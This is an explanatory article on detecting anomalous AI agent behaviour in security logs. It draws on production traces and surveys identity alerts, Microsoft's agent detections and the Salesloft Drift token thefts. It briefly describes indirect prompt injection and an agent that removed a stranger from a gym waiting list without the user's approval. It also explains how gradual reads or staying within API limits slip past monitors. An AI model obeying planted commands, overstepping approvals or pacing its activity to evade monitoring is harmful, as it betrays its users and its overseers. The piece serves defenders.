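# Behavioural anomaly detection for AI agent traffic

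## What is behavioural anomaly detection, and whose behaviour does it watch?

Behavioural anomaly detection is a computer-security technique in which software learns the usual activity of an account or machine and raises an alert when activity departs from it. It works alongside signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, such as a particular malicious file, that a program compares with each new event. Signatures miss attacks that nobody has described yet, and they miss an intruder who signs in with a real password and opens files that the account's owner might also open. Anomaly detection may catch this intruder, who will probably open different files than the owner usually does, open more of them, or open them at an odd hour.

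The idea goes back to the 1980s. A timeline in the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* starts with James P. Anderson, who wrote in a 1980 report for a classified customer that audit records, a computer's logs of who did what, could expose misuse. The research institute SRI began a prototype with US Navy funding in 1985, and Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model* in 1986. A system based on Denning's model keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares each new audit record with that profile, updates the profile, and reports whatever does not fit. Current products still work this way, with better statistics. But Denning's profiles described users, who were usually people working office hours.

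### A person, a batch job and an AI agent

Imagine a firm with a table of 200,000 customer records, and look at who reads it.

People are regular enough for software to learn their habits. A sales representative, for example, opens perhaps forty records on a working day, mostly for the same customers and from the same laptop. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security executive at Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics, says such tools have relied on predictable hours, a steady set of applications, familiar locations, and work that matches the person's role.

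A batch job is a scheduled program that runs the same fixed steps each time. The firm's nightly export, for example, copies all 200,000 records to a backup server at two in the morning. It reads a huge amount of data, but its behaviour is the easiest to describe. Its account reads one table once a night and writes to one server, so anything else the account does is suspect.

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses its own next steps and carries them out through tools, such as database queries or web requests. For example, if someone asks "which of our Norwegian customers look likely to cancel?", the model picks a query, reads the result, uses it to choose another query, perhaps opens some support emails, and continues until it has an answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from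 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop, in which the agent takes in instructions, fetches further context that depends on them, processes it and possibly acts, and may go back for more data several times. According to the draft, agents differ from the code-based automation that firms have run for over a decade because they make decisions autonomously under limited human supervision. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* also treats the language model as the central component, which lets agents "autonomously reason, plan, make decisions and take actions".

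One continuous run of an agent, from the request that starts it to its last action, is a session. Two sessions that begin with the same question can take different routes, and one might read forty records where the other reads four thousand. Either could be a sensible way to answer. (How far real agent traffic departs from human and batch traffic is a matter for measurement.)

Batch jobs and agents typically sign in with non-human identities, which are accounts, keys or tokens that software uses. A token is a piece of data that a sign-in system issues and the software presents with each request to prove its access. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) counts API keys, service accounts, SSH keys and other machine credentials as non-human identities. IBM's *The practitioner's guide to non-human identities* also includes AI agents, and claims that non-human identities outnumber human users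 by 50 to 1, though this is a vendor's figure. The category is useful for an inventory but much too broad to describe normal behaviour, because it covers both a nightly export and an AI agent.

### Whose name is in the log

An agent can hold access under its own identity or under a person's.

An agent with its own identity signs in as itself and has the permissions an administrator has granted it. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* recommends this for scheduled tasks, monitoring and background work with no user present. Microsoft distinguishes agents that run as a service from agents that have their own user-like account, which can include a mailbox. The directory marks these user-like accounts as agents, but they appear in the organisation chart and their tokens carry the same type label as a user's.

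Delegated access lets an agent act with the permissions of a particular person. In Microsoft's version, the agent receives a token from the person and exchanges it for access to the service it needs. An agent that summarises someone's inbox ought to work this way, because it should reach that inbox and nobody else's.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes employees and consumers who give their passwords to an agent, and others who run an agent on their own computer under their own account. The agent then impersonates the person. The log records both their actions under one name, so any software that learns how the account is normally used will learn a mix of the person's behaviour and the agent's.

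### From event to alert

The detection cycle begins when a program collects events, such as sign-ins, file openings and queries. Each event comes with a time, an account and some details of what happened.

From these it learns a baseline, a statistical description of what is usual for an identity, based on the identity's own history or on a peer group of similar identities. Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018) describe both approaches in *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, written for the analyst firm Gartner. They tell buyers to allow at least 30 days for a trial, partly so that the software can build its baselines. Microsoft's detector for implausible travel has a learning period of 14 days or 10 sign-ins, whichever comes first. Microsoft also switches off its detector for unfamiliar sign-ins for at least a new user's first five days. An agent also has a warm-up period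 in its first days, when its baseline rests on too little data to support reliable alerts.

The program then scores each new observation. The simplest score is the observation's difference from the average, divided by the standard deviation. If the sales representative opens 40 records a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, then a day with 90 records scores (90 − 40) / 10 = 5, which is far outside the usual range. Real products combine many such measures and often report a risk score from 0 to 100. They can score a single event or a whole session. The choice matters for agents because every query in a session may look ordinary while the total does not. Deciding what an agent's baseline should measure is harder than calculating the score.

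When the score passes a threshold, the program raises an alert and an analyst investigates. The analyst's verdict can feed back into detection. In Microsoft's detection service for agents, "confirm compromise" raises the agent's risk to high, which can trigger a policy that blocks the agent. "Confirm safe" clears the risk and stops the system from flagging similar activity. "Dismiss" is for activity that was correctly flagged but turned out to be harmless, and that the company still wants flagged next time.

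A detector can raise an alert on harmless activity, which is a false positive, or fail to raise one on harmful activity, which is a missed detection. Moving the alert threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Microsoft says it tunes its detector for unusual tokens to produce more false positives than comparable detectors so that it catches more stolen tokens.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, while its precision is the share of its alerts that turn out to be real problems. A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision, because harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones.

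A baseline can also be wrong from the start. Sadowski and colleagues warn that if an account behaves badly from the day profiling starts, that behaviour becomes the norm and never stands out. An agent that has read too many records since its first day, for example, would look normal. They also caution that developers and privileged users, such as system administrators, behave so irregularly that profiling them is "much more problematic". They were writing about people in 2018, but this caution seems to apply to agents too, because agents vary their steps by design.

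### UEBA and identity threat detection

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) products learn the usual behaviour of accounts and machines and score departures from it. Gartner published a guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014. Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*, a vendor's summary, describes the subject as patterns of human behaviour that might reveal insider threats, targeted attacks or financial fraud. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, Gartner coined the wider term in 2015 to include servers, routers and connected devices. UEBA products can use logs from applications, computers, networks and data stores, and add context from staff directories and personnel databases, so they can cover data access if the customer connects the right logs. Some products did not cover software accounts, though. Sadowski and colleagues noted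 that those aimed at malicious insiders monitored only staff and trusted outsiders, and excluded service accounts from the analysis.

Identity threat detection, often shortened to ITDR (the R is for "response"), looks for stolen or misused credentials, mostly in sign-in and directory records. Gartner (2022) introduced the term, arguing that attackers were targeting sign-in systems directly and that credential misuse had become a primary route of attack. ITDR uses a narrower range of records than UEBA. In July 2025, most of the detections Microsoft listed for its Entra ID Protection service concerned the address, device and browser behind a sign-in, the distance between two sign-ins, tokens with odd properties, leaked passwords, and suspicious changes that administrators make to the directory. One of the 18 sign-in detections on the list concerns how much a user reads, and fires when someone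 opens an unusual number of possibly sensitive files in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's document stores.

The boundary between the two is partly marketing. Walker's *Another category?* makes the case for ITDR on behalf of IBM, which sells such a product, and argues that behaviour analytics cannot tell whether an account lacks a second sign-in factor. That point is fair, because a missing factor is a setting that watching behaviour may not reveal. For agents, the records a product collects matter more than what the product is called. Sign-in records show that an agent signed in and which credential it used, but a defender needs data-access records to learn what it then read.

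### Permission and expectation

An access-control system decides whether an identity may do something, while a baseline helps show whether the identity usually does it. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post for the security vendor Splunk, Sharad applies this distinction to agents, writing that a defender can know who acted and that the action was permitted, but still not know whether anyone should have expected it.

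Whether an action is unusual is a separate question from whether it is permitted. An agent may try and fail every night to open a folder it has no rights to, which is forbidden but usual for that agent. Or it may have permission to read the whole customer table but never have read more than a few hundred rows at a time. If it then reads all 200,000 rows in ten minutes, the behaviour is unusual, but the access-control system approves each read. This is a bulk record read, which means reading a large share of a data set in a short time, whether or not each read is permitted.

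The agent should not have had such wide permission under the usual principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs. But applying that principle requires someone to know in advance what the task needs. Booth and colleagues put to the industry the open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Where firms respond by granting broad access, they have to rely more on checking the agent's behaviour against what they expect.

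### Four causes of one anomaly

Suppose that an agent which normally reads about 300 customer records in a session reads 60,000 one afternoon.

Someone may have stolen the agent's token. NIST points out that a bearer token works for whoever presents it, and that such credentials are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the token was stolen, an intruder is using the agent's identity, and the agent itself may have done nothing.

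The agent itself may instead have done the reading, on a stranger's orders. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and it can confuse the two. An attacker can hide a command in an email, a web page or a customer's support ticket and wait for an agent to read it. This is called indirect prompt injection (in direct prompt injection, someone gives the agent the hostile instruction outright).

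A misconfiguration could also cause this behaviour. Somebody may have connected the agent to the full table instead of just the Norwegian part, or a faulty setting may make it repeat a query that has already succeeded. No attacker is involved, and the agent may be following its configuration correctly.

The remaining possibility is that the agent made a mistake of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued with five foreign partners, treats behaviour risks separately from design and configuration risks. This separation is useful because a well-designed and correctly configured agent can still choose a bad way to reach its goal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later drew attention to a case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly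 approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

In the customer-table example, all four causes can leave the same entry in the data-access log, showing that one identity made 60,000 reads in one afternoon. A detector has data on the behaviour but not on its cause. Sadowski and colleagues write that software that learns normal behaviour without labelled examples can establish that something is abnormal, but an analyst has to judge whether it is bad. Product descriptions tend to blur the distinction between abnormal and bad. Microsoft describes a spike in an agent's sign-ins as a possible sign that an attacker is using automation, but an agent stuck in a retry loop could produce the same spike. The spike could also be harmless, if a manager has asked a bigger question than usual.

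An investigator has to look in other records to find the cause. The network address behind the requests may reveal a stolen token, and the history of the agent's settings may reveal a misconfiguration. The best evidence for hidden instructions and mistaken choices is the trace, the ordered record of the agent's model calls, tool calls and results in a session. A planted command should appear there in the text the model read just before its behaviour changed.

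## How does agent traffic differ from human and batch traffic?

People, batch jobs and AI agents can all read the same database, but their traffic differs in at least seven ways that logs can capture.

| | Person | Batch job | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of activity | Mostly working hours | The same scheduled time each run | Partly the hours of the people who give it work, partly around the clock |
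| Gaps between requests | Irregular, from seconds to hours | Short and regular | Seconds while it works, then minutes or hours while it waits for a person |
| Volume per session | Small, because people read slowly | Often large, and nearly constant | Usually small, occasionally enormous |
| Breadth of data touched | The customers or files the person is dealing with | The same tables every time | Depends on the question, and often includes descriptions of the tables |
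| Repetition | Returns to the same few customers | Repeats the whole run | Repeats pieces of earlier queries in new combinations |
| Variety of queries | Low through an office application, high for a data analyst | One or a few fixed queries | High, because the model writes new ones |
| Errors followed by retries | A few tries, then a call for help | Retries by a fixed rule | Changes something and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times |

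The batch column follows from the fixed steps of a batch job, and the person column is a rough description of office work. The agent column needs evidence, most of which comes from engineers who run language models for large numbers of users. Several groups published traces of this traffic in 2026. Many wanted to know how long to keep a conversation in GPU memory while an agent waits for its next step, so they measured gaps, volumes and triggers, which security teams also want to know.

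### The Ant Group trace

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs a platform for general-purpose agents on more than 10,000 graphics processors. The agents write and test code, analyse data, do office work and carry out automated operations. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed a two-week sample of the platform's traffic, which contains 11.69 million requests. Each request is one call to a language model. The requests belong to 1.42 million tasks, each with a single goal, and the tasks belong to 948,400 conversations, in which later tasks can draw on earlier ones. (The paper calls these conversations sessions, and the other traces use the word in the same wide sense, but a task is the closer match for one run of an agent.)

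People started 64.2% of the tasks and automation started 35.8%. The automated tasks were lighter, even though nobody was there to stop them.

| | Started by a person | Started by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Median requests per task | 2 | 2 |
| Requests per task, 99th percentile | 39 | 16 |
| Median input per request | 52,000 tokens | 27,400 tokens |
| Median duration of a task | 21.1 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
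| Duration of a task, 99th percentile | 24.5 minutes | 5.1 minutes |

(These tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes text. They have nothing to do with sign-in tokens.)

A likely reason is that much automated work consists of small jobs that recur all day. Zheng and colleagues grouped repeated instances of the same automated work and found that 88.3% of recurring tasks belonged to groups with a median interval of 30 minutes or less. Automated tasks also used a narrower set of tools. Running commands made up 81.5% of their tool calls, compared with 48.7% in tasks that people started, while searching and reading made up 8.4%, compared with 32.4%. An unattended agent may therefore look rather like a batch job, and a very large task would be more surprising from it than from an agent answering a person.

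Automated tasks started fairly evenly through the day and night, while the tasks that people started followed the working day. People started most of the tasks, so traffic across the whole platform still roughly followed office hours, and on weekday nights requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level.

The share of automated work also depends heavily on the product. The *AgentLogs* dataset (2026) covers sessions from May 2025 to September 2026 of GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which writes and repairs code. Developers started most of these sessions, for example by mentioning the agent in a comment (29.5%) or assigning it an issue to fix (18.0%). Failed runs of automated workflows started 1.9% of the sessions, and security, quality or coverage alerts started 0.3%. Scheduled runs were among the remaining 0.1%. Another 10.8% came through programming interfaces, chat and connected services, where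 either a person or a program could have made the request. Even if programs made all of those requests, automation would have started only about 13% of the sessions, far below Ant Group's 35.8%. When this agent is active at night, the usual reason is therefore probably that a developer is working then.

Ant Group's requests were also spread very unevenly across conversations. The median conversation had two requests, but one in a hundred had 250 or more. The top 5% of conversations made 56.1% of all requests, and the top 10% made 67.9%. Here too, the heavy use came mainly from people. Conversations that contained only human-started tasks made 61.0% of all requests, but 80.1% of those in the top 5% of conversations.

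*SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar skew at Bailian, Alibaba's service for running language models. In two clusters serving a commercial coding agent, the top quarter of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens during two peak hours on 29 May 2026. Very large sessions are therefore a small share of all sessions but still happen every day, so an average is a poor guide to what is normal for an agent.

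### Who sends each request

Starting a task is different from sending a request, because a single typed question may lead to fifty model calls. People started most tasks at Ant Group, but software sends most requests in agent traffic generally.

Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) measured agent traffic at Microsoft in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*. One trace covers eight days of Deep Research, an agent that answers a question through a long series of model calls and searches of company data. The application itself issued 89.3% of the 17 million model calls, and each message from a person led to an average of 9.38 calls. They compared it with Enterprise Chat, a chat assistant that also uses tools but in much shorter loops. There, the application issued 59.9% of the calls, and each message led to an average of 2.49 calls.

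In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found almost the same proportion as in Deep Research in a very different setting. They collected about eight months of everyday work by 43 developers, including themselves, with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The average session contained 8.9 steps that began with a person's message and 73.6 that began with a tool's result, so about 89% of the steps followed from the agent's own actions. Wang and colleagues likewise found that requests sent automatically by agents dominated both clusters at Bailian.

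This matters most for delegated access. If an employee does most of her work through an agent that uses her permissions, and reads of company data follow the same split as calls to the model, about nine in ten log entries under her name would come from the agent. Her baseline would then mostly reflect the agent's behaviour rather than hers.

### Short gaps and long waits

An agent waits for each tool call to finish before sending its next request, but the tools are usually fast. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports a median tool delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in two datasets, and Zhu and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds for tools against 5.7 seconds for the model to produce its output. Because the model takes most of the time, a database would receive a query only once every several seconds if each step contained one query.

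In Ant Group's data, the median time from the start of one request to the start of the next was 8.29 seconds in automatic tool loops and 16.95 seconds after user messages. These medians are close enough that a single ten-second gap would be very weak evidence of whether a person was involved. Long gaps are more informative. One gap in ten exceeded 51 seconds in tool loops, compared with 309 seconds after user messages.

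The apparent size of the difference depends on what each study counts as a gap. Arya and colleagues found that in Deep Research, the median pause was 7.5 seconds while the agent was working on a single message and 125 seconds when the pause ended with a new message from a person. Waits for a person made up only 7.0% of the gaps in Deep Research but 92.6% of the idle time, and the longest pause in any session was 7.9 days.

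Zhu and colleagues report a similar figure for their developers, whose agents spent 92.3% of total session time waiting for a person. Most of that waiting came from a few sessions that developers left open for hours or days. Capping each pause at one hour lowers the share to 64.3%, and the median session has only one message from a person, so the agent never waits for another. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, examined 35,037 sessions of a production coding agent over 24 hours. The median session was active for 20% of its lifetime, a figure that a few abandoned sessions cannot distort in the same way. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some ran overnight.

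Agent traffic tends to come in bursts, with requests seconds apart followed by a pause until someone replies. A person browsing customer records also leaves irregular gaps, but doesn't send requests in rapid runs. Batch jobs do, without pausing for anyone to reply. An agent that resumes after six hours of inactivity may just have been waiting for a user who was asleep.

An agent's pace also depends on the systems that serve it. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* uses a standard result from queueing theory, Little's law, to show how. In a steady state, the average number of sessions in progress is

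N = λ × T × (Z + R)

where λ is the rate at which new sessions arrive, T is the number of model calls in each, Z is the average time spent on tools or waiting between calls, and R is the average time the model takes to respond. Suppose one session arrives per minute, each makes 12 calls, and each call with its tool takes 10 seconds. A session then lasts two minutes, and on average two are in progress at once. If the model service slows down so that each round takes 30 seconds, six are in progress. The number of simultaneous sessions has tripled, although nobody has asked the agent to do more work.

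### How an agent queries a database

Calls to a model reveal little about the queries an agent sends to a database. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) examined these queries directly in a small laboratory study at the University of California, Berkeley. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required information from two databases. One task was to clean up customer information in one database and match it with user activity records in the other. The model attempted each task twice, and about half of the 44 attempts produced a correct answer. The researchers then labelled every action by hand.

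An average attempt took 12.67 queries:

| Purpose of the query | Average per attempt |
|---|---|
| Finding out which tables exist and sampling a few rows | 3.44 |
| Examining particular columns, such as their distinct values | 3.56 |
| Trying part of the final query | 4.28 |
| Trying the whole query | 1.26 |

The agent used more than half of its queries to learn what the data looked like, and only about a tenth to attempt the complete query. It usually looked at tables first, then at columns, and then tried partial and complete queries. But these phases overlapped a good deal, and the agent sometimes returned to exploring late in an attempt.

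The researchers repeated the experiment with hints, such as which column held the relevant information, and the average fell to 10.38 queries. An agent's traffic can therefore change when somebody improves its instructions, even if its task and permissions stay the same.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, make 50 independent attempts at each problem in a benchmark of database questions. They broke each query down into database steps, such as scanning a table, filtering its rows or joining it to another table. The distinct steps were often less than 10–20% of the total, so most of the work was duplicated. Some of the duplication comes from the test's design, because 50 attempts at the same question will scan the same tables.

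But production agents also repeat themselves. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 search queries from an agent that answers questions by searching. The 27% of distinct queries that occurred more than once accounted for 67.3% of all search calls. In another agent, 24% of the web addresses accounted for 64% of page fetches. An agent can return to the same material by a different route each time, whereas a batch job repeats its whole sequence of steps. Software that compares only the full text of database queries might overestimate how novel an agent's activity is, since two queries with different wording can scan the same table.

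### Neither short queries nor long reports

Database engineers mostly design for two kinds of work. An office application sends huge numbers of short queries that each fetch or change a few rows. When a support worker opens a customer's page, for example, the application puts the customer's number into a query that a programmer wrote years ago. An analytical job, such as totalling five years of sales by region, sends far fewer queries, but each may scan millions of rows.

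Giurgiu and Nidd (2025) argue in *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* that an agent's exploratory queries fit neither design. The queries are small, like an application's, but each may go to a different table or column, and many are about the database's structure rather than its contents. The agent's purpose is analytical, but it works through many small queries whose number and order nobody knows in advance.

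Their example is an agent at a logistics company that has to find unusual delivery delays. The agent knows the database has tables about shipments and deliveries, but not what they are called. It searches for table names containing "delivery" or "delay", reads five rows from a promising table, and infers that two columns hold the expected and actual delivery times. It subtracts one from the other and averages the delays by region. If the averages look unremarkable, it tries another table. Giurgiu and Nidd offer this as an illustration, without measurements, but the steps closely resemble the phases in the Berkeley study.

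A rule that flags any query outside a short list suits a nightly export, but it would flag an agent's normal work.

People also explore databases. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes a study in which people answered questions from a database while researchers recorded them thinking aloud. The recordings available for seven participants who wrote their queries by hand show that they explored the tables first, then built their queries clause by clause, checking each piece as it ran. The sample is small, but most data analysts would probably recognise the method. Agents differ much more from support workers, whose application sends fixed queries, than from analysts.

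Agents could in principle explore far faster than any analyst. Liu and colleagues write that a single agent could theoretically issue hundreds or thousands of requests a second, and they imagine groups of agents working on one question. But Ant Group's agents mostly worked one step at a time. Among pairs of model requests that branched off from the same earlier request, only 0.225% overlapped in time. Database traffic can still be high, because one tool call can start a script that sends thousands of queries. Ant Group's agents had plenty of opportunity to run scripts, since 52.2% of their tool calls ran commands, more than any other kind.

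### Errors followed by retries

When a batch job fails, it normally stops or retries according to a rule a programmer set. A person who gets the same error five times will probably ask a colleague. An agent reads the error message, changes something and tries again, and it may keep doing this for a very long time.

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two freely downloadable models, Gemma and Qwen, on five sets of test tasks. They tested each model with its reasoning mode on and then off. In one extreme case, the agent using Gemma with reasoning off got stuck on the data-analytics tasks. It tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of those attempts failed. It averaged 108.8 turns per task, where a turn is one round of tool calls and results, and its longest run took 786 turns. With reasoning on, it averaged 18.0 turns on the same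 tasks.

This failure rate is not typical, and the researchers saw nothing as severe in their other combinations of model and task. But it means that one model setting can multiply an agent's activity by six without any attacker or change in the work. The repeated failures are also a useful clue, because a long run of failed edits looks different from a long run of successful reads, even if both contain several hundred actions.

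### From model calls to customer records

The production traces mostly count model calls, which are a poor measure of how many business records an agent reads. An agent can make twenty calls to draft a letter without touching a database, or one call that produces a query for an entire table. Record reads probably share the bursts and uneven volumes of model calls, since the agent makes both in the same loop, but this is an inference that the traces do not test. Much of the evidence also comes from coding agents, and a customer-support agent may behave very differently.

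In an invented example, a company has a table of 48,000 customer records. A support worker reads about 60 records a day, and at that rate would need 800 working days, more than three years, to read the whole table. A nightly job reads the whole table with one fixed query. An AI support agent runs 200 sessions a day. It reads a median of 6 records per session, and the middle half of its sessions read between 4 and 9.

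One night, a single session of the support agent reads all 48,000 records in 40 minutes.

The nightly job reads exactly 48,000 records from the same table every night, so if it read only six one night, someone should find out why. An ordinary agent session reads about six records, and a session that reads 48,000 is at 8,000 times the median. That session reads 1,200 records a minute, about as many as the agent usually reads in a day.

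The rest of the agent's behaviour need not change. It normally reads this table, and if customers write in at night, the hour isn't unusual either. The pace could also be ordinary. If the agent fetched the records in pages of 200, it would need 240 fetches. At one every ten seconds, that is slightly slower than the median tool loop at Ant Group. With one model call per fetch, the session would still be smaller than the largest 1% of conversations there. If the agent wrote a script to fetch all the pages, a log of model calls might contain just one tool call for the entire table.

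## Why do identity alerts built for people miss a bulk record read?

Most identity alerts look for signs that someone else is using an account. In the support-agent example, the agent reads all 48,000 customer records with its own token, from its own server and within its permissions, so everything these alerts check looks the same as on any other night.

### Six alerts and one large read

An impossible-travel alert compares two sign-ins by the same account. If an employee signs in from Oslo at nine and from Singapore at ten, she would have to travel about 10,000 kilometres in an hour, so someone else probably made one of the sign-ins. The support agent runs on one server, so the distance between any two of its sign-ins is zero.

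Alerts for unfamiliar devices or addresses work on people because a thief rarely has the employee's laptop or access to her network. An AI agent's bulk read comes from the same machine, software and address as its small reads, so it doesn't trigger these alerts.

An odd-hours alert would fire if a support worker started opening customer files at three in the morning. But the agent answers customers who write at night, so its baseline already includes that hour.

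Another common alert counts sign-ins, since a sudden rise may mean that a program is using stolen credentials. It misses the bulk read because the agent signs in only once, to get a token. The customer database then checks that token on each read, usually without involving the sign-in system, so the sign-in log contains one entry whether the agent reads six records or 48,000.

Suppose a token lasts an hour and the agent signs in once per session. The bulk read takes 40 minutes, so it needs one sign-in, and the day's total stays at about 200. Even if the agent spread the read over ten hours, it would need only nine more sign-ins than usual.

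A failed-access alert fires when an account tries to open something it doesn't have permission to open. The agent has permission to read the table, so every request succeeds and the alert doesn't fire. If an administrator had restricted the agent to a few hundred records, the alert could fire, but the access-control system would already have blocked the bulk read.

The last of the usual alerts fires when an account uses a resource for the first time. The support agent uses the customer database all day, so a bulk read from it doesn't trigger this alert. Sign-in systems also tend to treat a whole application as one resource, so a token for the database may look the same whichever table the agent reads.

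Making identity alerts more sensitive would not help them catch a bulk record read, because the values they check are the same as in a normal session.

Microsoft defines sign-in risk as the probability that a sign-in request does not come from the account's authorised owner. Hidden instructions, a misconfiguration or the agent's own mistake can cause a bulk read even when no outsider has the agent's credentials. A low risk score would then be correct, even though the agent had read the whole table. A stolen token could raise the score, because the thief's requests may come from an unfamiliar address.

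### Agents under a person's name or a service account

Delegated access causes problems even for alerts that count records. Suppose a support manager opens an average of 60 records a day, with a standard deviation of 15. She then starts using an agent that reads an average of 600 records a day under her name, with a standard deviation of 900 because a few of its sessions are very large. If their daily counts vary independently, the combined baseline has an average of 660 and a standard deviation of about 900.

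If the account reads 3,000 records in a day, it scores (3,000 − 60) / 15 = 196 against the manager's own habits but only (3,000 − 660) / 900 = 2.6 against the combined baseline, so a detector with a threshold of 3 would raise no alert. At that rate the agent could read the whole 48,000-record table in 16 days. Reading it all in one night would still score about 53, so a gradual read is much harder to detect against the combined baseline than a sudden one.

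An agent with its own account can escape volume rules for a different reason. The nightly export reads 48,000 records and would break almost any limit designed for people. An analyst who has closed the same harmless alert thirty times will sensibly exempt the account that runs the export. But she may exempt all service accounts at once to avoid similar alerts from other batch jobs. The exemption would then cover any agent that later signs in with a service account.

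Exempting the export adds little risk as long as its volume stays constant and someone checks that it does. An agent's volume varies from session to session, so exempting the agent removes a check that the company needs.

### Microsoft's alerts for agents

Microsoft has built alerts specifically for agents, and in May 2026 it listed six in Entra ID Protection, the part of its sign-in service that scores risk.

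| Detection | What sets it off | Would the support agent's bulk read set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets a resource it does not usually use | No, it uses the customer database every day |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | No, it signs in once |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach a resource it has no right to use | No, it has permission |
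| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a person whose account is already flagged | No, it uses its own identity |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator reports that the agent is compromised | Only after someone has found the problem another way |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns that Microsoft knows about | Probably not, since the agent is making its usual kind of request |

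None of the six detections counts the records an agent reads. They closely resemble the alerts for people but omit travel and device alerts, which make little sense for software on a server. Only the unfamiliar-resource and sign-in-spike detections explicitly compare an agent with its own past behaviour.

All six were also "offline" detections in May, meaning Entra calculated them after the sign-in. Microsoft says these can take up to 48 hours to appear in the reports, while the bulk read in the example takes 40 minutes. An alert also does not stop the agent by itself, so Microsoft tells companies in its deployment guidance to pair the detections with an access policy that blocks risky agents.

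The detections cover only agents registered on Microsoft's identity platform for agents. Microsoft puts other software identities in a separate report on workload identities. An agent that signs in with an employee's password, or with an API key from another service, would therefore not appear among the risky agents.

Microsoft may have extended the list since May, and in June it still labelled the agent detections a preview. According to Microsoft (2026), Entra has since July combined identity-related signals from several of the company's products within the same time window, so several moderate warnings can add up to a high risk score. The description covers users and doesn't mention agents. Combining signals could help detect a bulk read if one of the other products reported the reading, but not if every signal came from a sign-in that looked ordinary.

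### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to an AI chat agent's integration to copy customer data from many companies. The agent, Drift, is made by the sales-software firm Salesloft and answers visitors on a company's website. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's threat researchers knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

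Google attributes the thefts to a hacking group it calls UNC6395, which obtained Drift's tokens and presented them directly to Salesforce. The security chief of the identity company Okta said in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that his working hypothesis was a single script that hit all the targets at once. Although the thief was not an AI agent, the case is useful here because it involves valid credentials, a non-human identity and very large reads.

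In Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the group systematically exported large volumes of data between 8 and 18 August. The group counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce system, then ran queries for the records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues judge that the group mainly wanted more credentials, and found it searching the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also reports mass copying from several kinds of Salesforce record in its *Threat Brief*.

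Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company and one of the victims, published an unusually detailed log of the theft. All times are in UTC.

| Time in August 2025 | What the thief did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Signed in from an Amazon cloud address and listed the kinds of record available |
| 13th, 19:33 | Signed in again, fetched the description of the support-case table and ran a broad query on it |
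| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and looked up the limits on the programming interface |
| 16th, 19:26 | Signed in and counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11:23 | Signed in from a new address, at the hosting company DigitalOcean |
| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Ran one bulk job that copied the text of the support cases |
| 17th, 11:15:42 | Deleted the job to hide the evidence |

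The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds and needed a single sign-in. The log lists only four sign-ins over the six days, which would hardly look like a spike. Cloudflare believes the thief looked up the interface's limits to stay within them and avoid detection.

The days of preparation might have been easier to notice, because a website chat tool has little obvious reason to count every user in a company's Salesforce system. But the same requests could be routine for an AI agent that answers questions from a database. In the Berkeley experiment, such an agent spent more than half its queries finding out what the data looked like.

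Unlike the support agent, the thief used unfamiliar addresses. Larsen and colleagues list 20 of them, including 18 exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The requests also came with software labels such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which Google classed as malicious. An alert for unfamiliar addresses or software could have caught the requests if it covered the account that Drift used.

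Little is known about whether the victims had such alerts. Cloudflare says its response began on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, but does not say whether it had any alert on the Drift account. Zscaler, a security company that was also a victim, told CyberScoop that its first alert came from Salesforce a week after the thefts ended. The alert was about unauthorised addresses using Zscaler's Drift token. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but left the token active, intending to retire it by the end of August. Any use of the token in mid-August was therefore suspicious, and recognising this would not have required statistics.

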